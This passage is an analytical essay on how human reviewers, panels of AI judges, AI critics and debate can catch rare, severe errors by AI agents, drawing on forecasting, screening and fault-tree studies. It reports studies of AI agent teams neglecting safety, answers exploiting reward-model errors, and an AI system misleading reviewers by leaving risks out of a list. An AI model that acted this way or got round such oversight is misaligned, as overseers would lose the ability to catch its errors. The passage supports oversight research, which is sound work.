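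The same mistake makes forecasts of likely events too confident. In an example from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), two experts start at 80% and each rise to about 89%. Multiplying their odds gives 98.5% instead of the correct 94.1%, because it counts the starting point twice.

The reviewers' evidence may also overlap. If both had read the same log, the second opinion would add nothing, so the combined chance should stay at 1 in 1,000. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) notes that extremising does little for teams that share information well, such as superforecaster teams, and that shared information can even justify making a forecast less extreme.

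Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. However, a company can't safely use this method for unprecedented disasters, because it has no reliable starting point and may not know how much its reviewers' evidence overlaps.

### Letting any reviewer stop an action

When reviewers only allow or deny an action, the company has to decide how many objections should stop it. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each misses 30% of dangerous actions and objects to 5% of harmless ones. All three miss the same dangerous action only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), but at least one of them objects to 14.3% of harmless actions (1 − 0.95³). If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, the options compare as follows:

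| What stops the action | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | False alarms per dangerous action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer's objection | 30% | 5% | about 710 |
| Any one of three reviewers | 2.7% | 14.3% | about 1,470 |
| At least two of three reviewers | 21.6% | 0.7% | about 90 |

A majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms but still lets through more than a fifth of the dangerous actions. It suits cases where both kinds of mistake are about equally harmful. If a missed danger could be catastrophic, the any-reviewer rule is better.

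Compared with a single reviewer, though, the rule needlessly stops about 3,400 more actions for each extra dangerous one it catches. It also requires about 73,000 more reviews, or 325 hours of work at 16 seconds each.

Part of the gain comes from objecting more often. In the bell-curve model used for visual search, a single reviewer who objected to 14.3% of harmless actions would miss about 14% of dangerous ones, down from 30%. A company could get more than half of the improvement by persuading one person to object on weaker evidence. The other two reviewers provide the rest, but only if they catch different dangerous actions.

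### When reviewers miss the same things

Tammet and colleagues model overlap between two sources by assuming they act as a single source some of the time and independently the rest of the time. If three reviewers acted as a single reviewer half of the time, they would all miss a dangerous action 16% of the time, six times as often as independent reviewers. Even if they did so only a fifth of the time, they would all miss it 8% of the time.

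Three engineers who saw only the command that Grigorev approved would probably have made the same mistake, because none of them would have known about the old state file. Adding judges can also fail to help when they can see the evidence. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites earlier research on visual search in which two people together missed about as many rare targets as the better of the two did alone.

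A company could measure how often two reviewers miss the same dangerous commands by planting some among real ones. If each reviewer misses 30% of the planted commands and their errors are independent, about 9% should get past both. If 25% get past both, the second reviewer reduces the misses by only five percentage points, and the company might do better to give that person different information or other work.

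Breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria uses something close to a majority vote. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether it would be better for one person to read each image and spend the time saved on test cases. The participants, mostly students, searched for simulated tumours. In the double-reading version, 4% of images contained a target. In the single-reading version, each participant searched half as many of these images, plus extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and got feedback only on those.

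In the more realistic of two experiments, the targets were blurry discs that were hard to tell from the background. People found more of them with the test cases, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. The other experiment used letters that were easier to recognise and gave weak evidence of a gain in sensitivity.

Only seven pairs of people did the double reading in each experiment, so the study could have missed a modest difference. It also compared the two methods with each other, not with one person reading without test cases, so it doesn't show how much either method helps. If the two methods are equally good at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, a company should choose test cases when misses do much more harm than false alarms. The researchers thought a 20% false-alarm rate would be too high for cancer screening.

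### Panels of AI judges

Developers can also combine several reward models, so an answer cannot get a high score just by exploiting a mistake in one of them. Afrin and Shihab studied how well this works when a system writes many answers and the combined models pick the best.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel's scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a dangerous answer by three points, their scores are the same as they would be if the answer were three points better. Agreement within the panel therefore does not rule out a serious error. To detect a shared error, developers need outside evidence, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem, but that evidence may not exist for a catastrophe.

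In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four AI judges were only about as informative as 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between their errors. The true correlation may be lower, because the researchers measured errors against another AI judge's scores. Any mistake by that judge would look like an error shared by the whole panel.

Selection makes the remaining errors more important. If errors follow a bell curve or have lighter tails, Afrin and Shihab's limit on how far the winning answer is overrated, leaving aside any constant bias, is

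√(2 × *v* × ln *K*)

where *v* is now the variance of the panel's average error and *K* is the number of answers. Halving the variance therefore gives the same limit for 1,024 answers as a single judge has for 32. That is useful protection, but a developer who searches through still more answers can use it up. If the errors have a heavy tail, as in Kwa and colleagues' worst case, this limit does not apply.

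Combining judges helped modestly in a test on 120 school mathematics problems. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. A panel of five judges picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average. The panel also overrated its chosen answers by less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, including using only the lowest, did not clearly beat a plain average. Since the answers were harmless, the test doesn't show whether a panel would notice a rare danger.

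### When everyone leaves safety to someone else

The judges discussed so far each examined the whole case. In a team that divides up the work, each member may do their own part well while nobody checks the overall result. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of AI agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

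In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

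When run on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, a single agent wrote programs that caught about 59 percentage points more of the cases than those written by a manager and eight coders. The difference was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sepsis cases, or to fix the problem if they noticed it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

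This adjustment alone doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the difference. Another AI model had labelled the agents' behaviour after being told how each program performed, which may have influenced its labels. Experiments that changed the teams provide better evidence. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, worked better, but not for every model. The most reliable method also included a written safety specification from the manager.

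The explanation fits less well in a second task, where agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and differences in testing and fixing explained part of the gap consistently for only one of the five models. All the models came from one company.

Unlike agents who write separate parts of a program, human reviewers judge the same action, but they could also assume that somebody else has checked the backups. A company that uses the any-reviewer rule could have each person decide before seeing the others' answers, and make one of them responsible for confirming that a copy of the data will survive.

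## Splitting a judgement into parts and adding AI help

A company can break a hard question into easier ones instead of putting it to more people. For example, someone who can't estimate how many customers a leak would affect may be able to roughly estimate how many files an agent can read and how many customers each file lists. An AI system can help by checking the parts or pointing out flaws in an answer.

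### Estimating large quantities

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people to estimate quantities such as the area of the United States. Some guessed directly, while others estimated several components to multiply together. The researchers scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was:

| Quantity | True value | Typical error of a direct guess | Typical error in parts |
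|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 times | 1.9 times |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 times | 1.7 times |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 46 times | 6.9 times |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17 times | 10 times |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20 times | 16 times |
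| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 times | 11 times |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 times | 20 times |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 times | 47 times |

Splitting the question improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, although the gains for trousers and shoes could easily be due to chance. It made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps when a quantity is extreme and people are very unsure of it, as long as the parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

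They describe the gain for the large quantities as almost twentyfold, which is misleading because they subtracted one error from the other (93 − 1.9 for car accidents, for example) and took the median of the differences. If we divide the errors instead, the median improvement is about fourfold, which is still a large gain from asking a few extra questions.

The question about immigrants went badly partly because splitting it required people to estimate a large quantity, the US population, to reach a small one. Their median estimate of the population was wrong by a factor of about two. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest supplying such figures whenever somebody already knows them.

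Splitting can also expose absurd numbers. A 1975 paper by Armstrong and others reported that a Philadelphia radio station had received 66.5 billion cards in a contest. The correct number was 66.5 million, but the authors missed the misprint and other papers repeated it. Dividing 66.5 billion by the US population, then about 200 million, would have shown that the figure implied more than 300 cards per person.

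"Extreme" in this study means a number with at least seven digits, and the answers had no real consequences. The results are still encouraging for judgements of severity, which often require estimating how many deaths, customers or dollars a failure would involve. The results are less useful for small probabilities, because MacGregor and Armstrong did not test any, though they expected direct guesses to go wrong for numbers like 1 in 10 million too.

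### Multiplying the steps to a disaster

To estimate the chance of a disaster, people often list the steps that would lead to it and multiply their probabilities. For an agent to wipe out a company's data, say, it might have to load the wrong file, misread an instruction, choose a destructive command, get approval, have access to the live systems and delete the backups as well. Suppose each step has a 0.3 chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, but a reviewer puts each at 0.5:

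true chance = 0.3⁶ = 0.07%

judged chance = 0.5⁶ = 1.6%

The reviewer's answer is about 21 times too high, although no single estimate was off by more than a factor of 1.7. If the reviewer had estimated each step at 0.2, the answer would have been about 11 times too low.

These results are so bad because all six errors are in the same direction. If errors of the same size had been in random directions, the product would typically have been wrong by a factor of about 3.5. A cautious or careless person who answers all six questions is likely to make correlated errors, and so are reviewers with the same training. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

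The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Someone who is unsure about every step and gives each a probability of 0.5 will put the chance of disaster at 12.5% with three steps, 1.6% with six and 0.02% with twelve. They could make almost any danger look negligible by splitting it into enough steps. A reviewer can test for this by splitting the same danger up in two ways and comparing the estimates. If they differ a hundredfold, neither deserves much trust.

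Another mistake is to judge each step as if the others had not happened. Suppose each of the six steps has a 30% chance of happening, but one misunderstanding by the agent would cause all of them. The chance of disaster is then close to 30%, about 400 times what the reviewer would get by multiplying the six chances together.

Engineers have made this mistake with safety systems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, that had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. If each system failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would fail together once in 100,000 times. But their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems.

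### Listing the ways something could happen

Disasters can also happen in several ways, and people's estimates of how likely they are depend on whether someone lists those ways. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events. "Death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" tends to seem more likely than "death from an accident", although they mean the same thing. Listing the ways an event could happen raises its judged probability, and listing what could happen instead lowers it.

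*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 doctors at Stanford, who read a description of a patient with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", and put the last of these at 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, which the first group should have counted under "none of the above". They gave these three and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69%. Their estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

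Another 52 doctors, in Tel Aviv, read about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

In the first experiment, the longer list probably reminded some doctors of diagnoses they had forgotten, so it may have improved their estimates. The second experiment shows exaggeration, because each group's estimate was higher than the frequency in published medical research. A longer list of dangers can therefore remind people of possibilities they had forgotten but also lead them to exaggerate the risk.

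The exaggeration could be enormous for rare dangers. Suppose a form lists 20 ways an agent could cause a catastrophe, each with a true chance of 1 in 1 million. If a reviewer never writes anything below 1%, the 20 answers will add up to at least 20%, when the true total is 1 in 50,000. A shorter form would give a lower total without making the reviewer any better at judging small probabilities.

What a list includes also changes decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. An agent that asked permission to fix "problems such as duplicate files" might similarly distract a reviewer from worse possibilities.

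Redelmeier and colleagues recommend describing the alternatives in as much detail as the possibility under consideration. A form that lists ways a command could do harm should therefore also list ways it could be harmless. Asking for frequencies rather than probabilities should help too, since Tversky and Koehler found a weaker effect when people judged frequencies. But scaling down the total by a fixed amount wouldn't work, because Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's probabilities for the parts sometimes add up to less than their probability for the whole.

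### What the list leaves out

Engineers often organise the possible causes of a failure in a diagram called a fault tree. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches in *Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper reprinted in 2012. They showed students a tree of reasons a car might not start and asked them to estimate the share of failures each branch caused. The full tree had six branches for specific problems, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems".

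Students who saw the full tree attributed 46.8% of failures to the starting system, ignition, mischief or other problems. A second group saw a tree without the first three, so they should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems". They put 14% there and raised their estimates for the battery, fuel system and engine. In another experiment, people who saw a shortened tree thought cars failed to start less often overall.

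Professional mechanics made the same mistake. They should have raised "all other problems" from 6% to 44.1%, but raised it only to 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as other people. But the mechanics made 41% of the necessary adjustment, compared with 16% and 28% in the two groups of students who saw shortened trees. Their experience may have helped, but with only 29 mechanics it is hard to tell.

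Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure what belongs under "other", or may trust the person who drew the tree to have included everything important. The third is especially worrying if an AI system lists its own risks, because the system could mislead reviewers by leaving out a branch, without stating anything false.

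Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. A company's checklist could therefore make leaks seem a greater danger than deletions just by having five entries for leaks and one for deletions. Reviewers should list the dangers themselves before they see anyone else's list. This would reduce the checklist writer's influence, though it won't reveal dangers that nobody knows about.

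### Checking an answer sentence by sentence

People can also check an AI system's answer in parts. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence about each, picks out relevant quotations and explains what they imply. It then rates each claim and the sentence as a whole. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence.

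Jain and colleagues reached an overall accuracy of 91.3%, which implies that people who could see this evidence judged about 85% of the least certain sentences correctly. Combining their verdicts with the AI's worked because people and the AI tended to misjudge different sentences. As the AI became less confident, its accuracy fell faster than people's.

The kind of help that worked best across all the sentences was not the best for the difficult ones that the AI left to people. As raters gained practice, help that included the AI's own conclusions began to make them less accurate. A company would therefore have to keep testing whether its AI assistant still helps.

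Jain and colleagues checked individual sentences because it was easier to establish the correct verdict for a sentence than for a whole answer. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it misses some serious errors. For example, every sentence in an answer about two painkillers might pass the check even though the answer never mentions that they are dangerous together.

### AI-written critiques

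An AI critic describes possible flaws in another system's answer, so that a person only has to check specific complaints. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained such critics in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who read the critiques found flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had deliberately added to mislead them. A critic can help with omissions, for example, because a reader who hasn't studied the original text can't tell what a summary has left out.

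McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, spent about 50 minutes on each program. A critic based on GPT-4 caught far more of the bugs than the reviewers did.

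The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. When people edited its comments, the resulting reviews caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone but contained fewer invented ones. Critics that made more complaints found more real bugs but also raised more false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers previously rated flawless. The difference overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Even so, the result suggests that human ratings used to train ChatGPT contained errors that a critic could find.

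The best models are now far ahead of the critic in this study and would surely find more bugs. But when serious flaws are rare, even a good critic can raise many false alarms for each real flaw, as software that flags dangerous commands does. Those false alarms would use up much of reviewers' limited attention. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics could add their own consistent biases to the ratings used for training.

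### Becoming surer of a wrong answer

Checking an answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about surgery, two areas of law, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

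GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on about 74%, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, and one wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

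Some of this is reasonable. Suppose research exposes a fifth of the AI's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing wrong should then be 79% confident, even though the answer may be one of the four-fifths of wrong answers that research doesn't expose. Their confidence in the exposed answers should fall to zero, so their average confidence across all wrong answers should drop to about 63%. In the experiment, the average rose. Participants must therefore have either given too much weight to evidence that agreed with GPT-4 or trusted GPT-4 too little before they began.

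Half of the participants also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not make them more accurate, and they may have done slightly worse. GPT-4 is poorly placed to direct people to errors it has not detected. Experts looked at the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

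These results also cast doubt on an earlier success. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On the factual questions, longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers, perhaps because people talked longer about harder questions. Answering this way improves test scores, but it means people don't check the model's answers to the questions they know least about.

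### Letting two AI systems argue

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping each system would expose the other's mistakes. Debate might also counter confirmation bias, since people would hear the case against an answer without having to find it themselves.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

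The gain is promising, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the evidence for this is weak because the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

The comparison with a single adviser also doesn't show that debate is better than asking an AI for its honest answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using such a method had beaten people who just saw a leading model's own answer. That demanding standard matters for everyday questions, but it is less relevant when people suspect that the AI is deceiving them, because they can't then rely on its answer.

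Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. AI judges may do better when their advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers that worked together to resolve their differences helped weaker AI judges more than debaters did in 10 of 12 comparisons, but no human judges took part.

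These methods may also become less effective as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research on four kinds of oversight, each set up as a game between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate did best for a given difference in ability, but the overseer's chance of success fell in all four games as the other system got stronger.

### Rare and severe errors

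None of these experiments tested whether AI help lets people catch errors that are both rare and severe. Nearly every program in the main tests by McAleese and colleagues contained a bug. A quarter of the answers that Recchia and colleagues used were wrong, and one of the two statements in each of Carro and colleagues' debates was false. Jain and colleagues used a realistic sample of sentences from Gemini, but they did not select errors for severity. Some of the errors tested, such as mistranslated Lojban sentences, were harmless.

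AI help could work better for rare dangers than these results suggest. People demand more evidence before they report a danger when dangers are rare, but rarity should not have this effect on an AI critic that examines each answer separately. A person still has to decide whether to believe the critic's warnings, though, and may start to dismiss the real ones if nearly all of them are false alarms.

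A realistic test would be expensive. To estimate the share of severe flaws that reviewers miss to within about ten percentage points, researchers would need around 100 flaws. If 1 in 1,000 programs had one, reviewers would have to check 100,000 programs. At 50 minutes each, that would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Inserting flaws into 1 in 100 programs, about the rate of cancer in the radiologists' experiment, would cut this to about four years. A large AI company could afford that, particularly if it inserted the flaws into code that its engineers were going to review anyway.

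### When harmless steps do harm together

Splitting a judgement works best when the harm of the whole is the sum of the harm of its parts. Often it isn't. The harm of two actions together is

harm(A and B) = harm(A) + harm(B) + interaction

and a reviewer who looks at A and B separately never sees the last term. Unpacking an old state file does no harm by itself. Running `terraform destroy` would also have been fine if the state file had listed only duplicates. Grigorev lost his database because the agent did both.

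Slovic and colleagues give a similar example from aircraft design. The DC-10 failed on several early flights because its designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. An engineer could have checked the cargo compartment and the controls separately without finding the problem.

AI critics may miss such problems too. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short pieces of code, and say they did not investigate bugs spread across many lines of a program. Dividing the work between several critics could make this worse if each saw only one part.

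Reviewers also can't solve the problem by checking every combination of steps, because an agent that takes 20 steps creates 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Comparing the situation before the first step with the situation after the last one is more practical. Hossain and colleagues' most effective display did something similar by spelling out the combined effect of an agent's steps.

A reviewer could therefore check the parts first and then answer one question about the whole, such as "What will exist after this that doesn't exist now, and what will be gone?" Reviewers can often use software to answer that for files and servers. It is much harder for a medical treatment, and harder still for thousands of interacting decisions by different AI systems.
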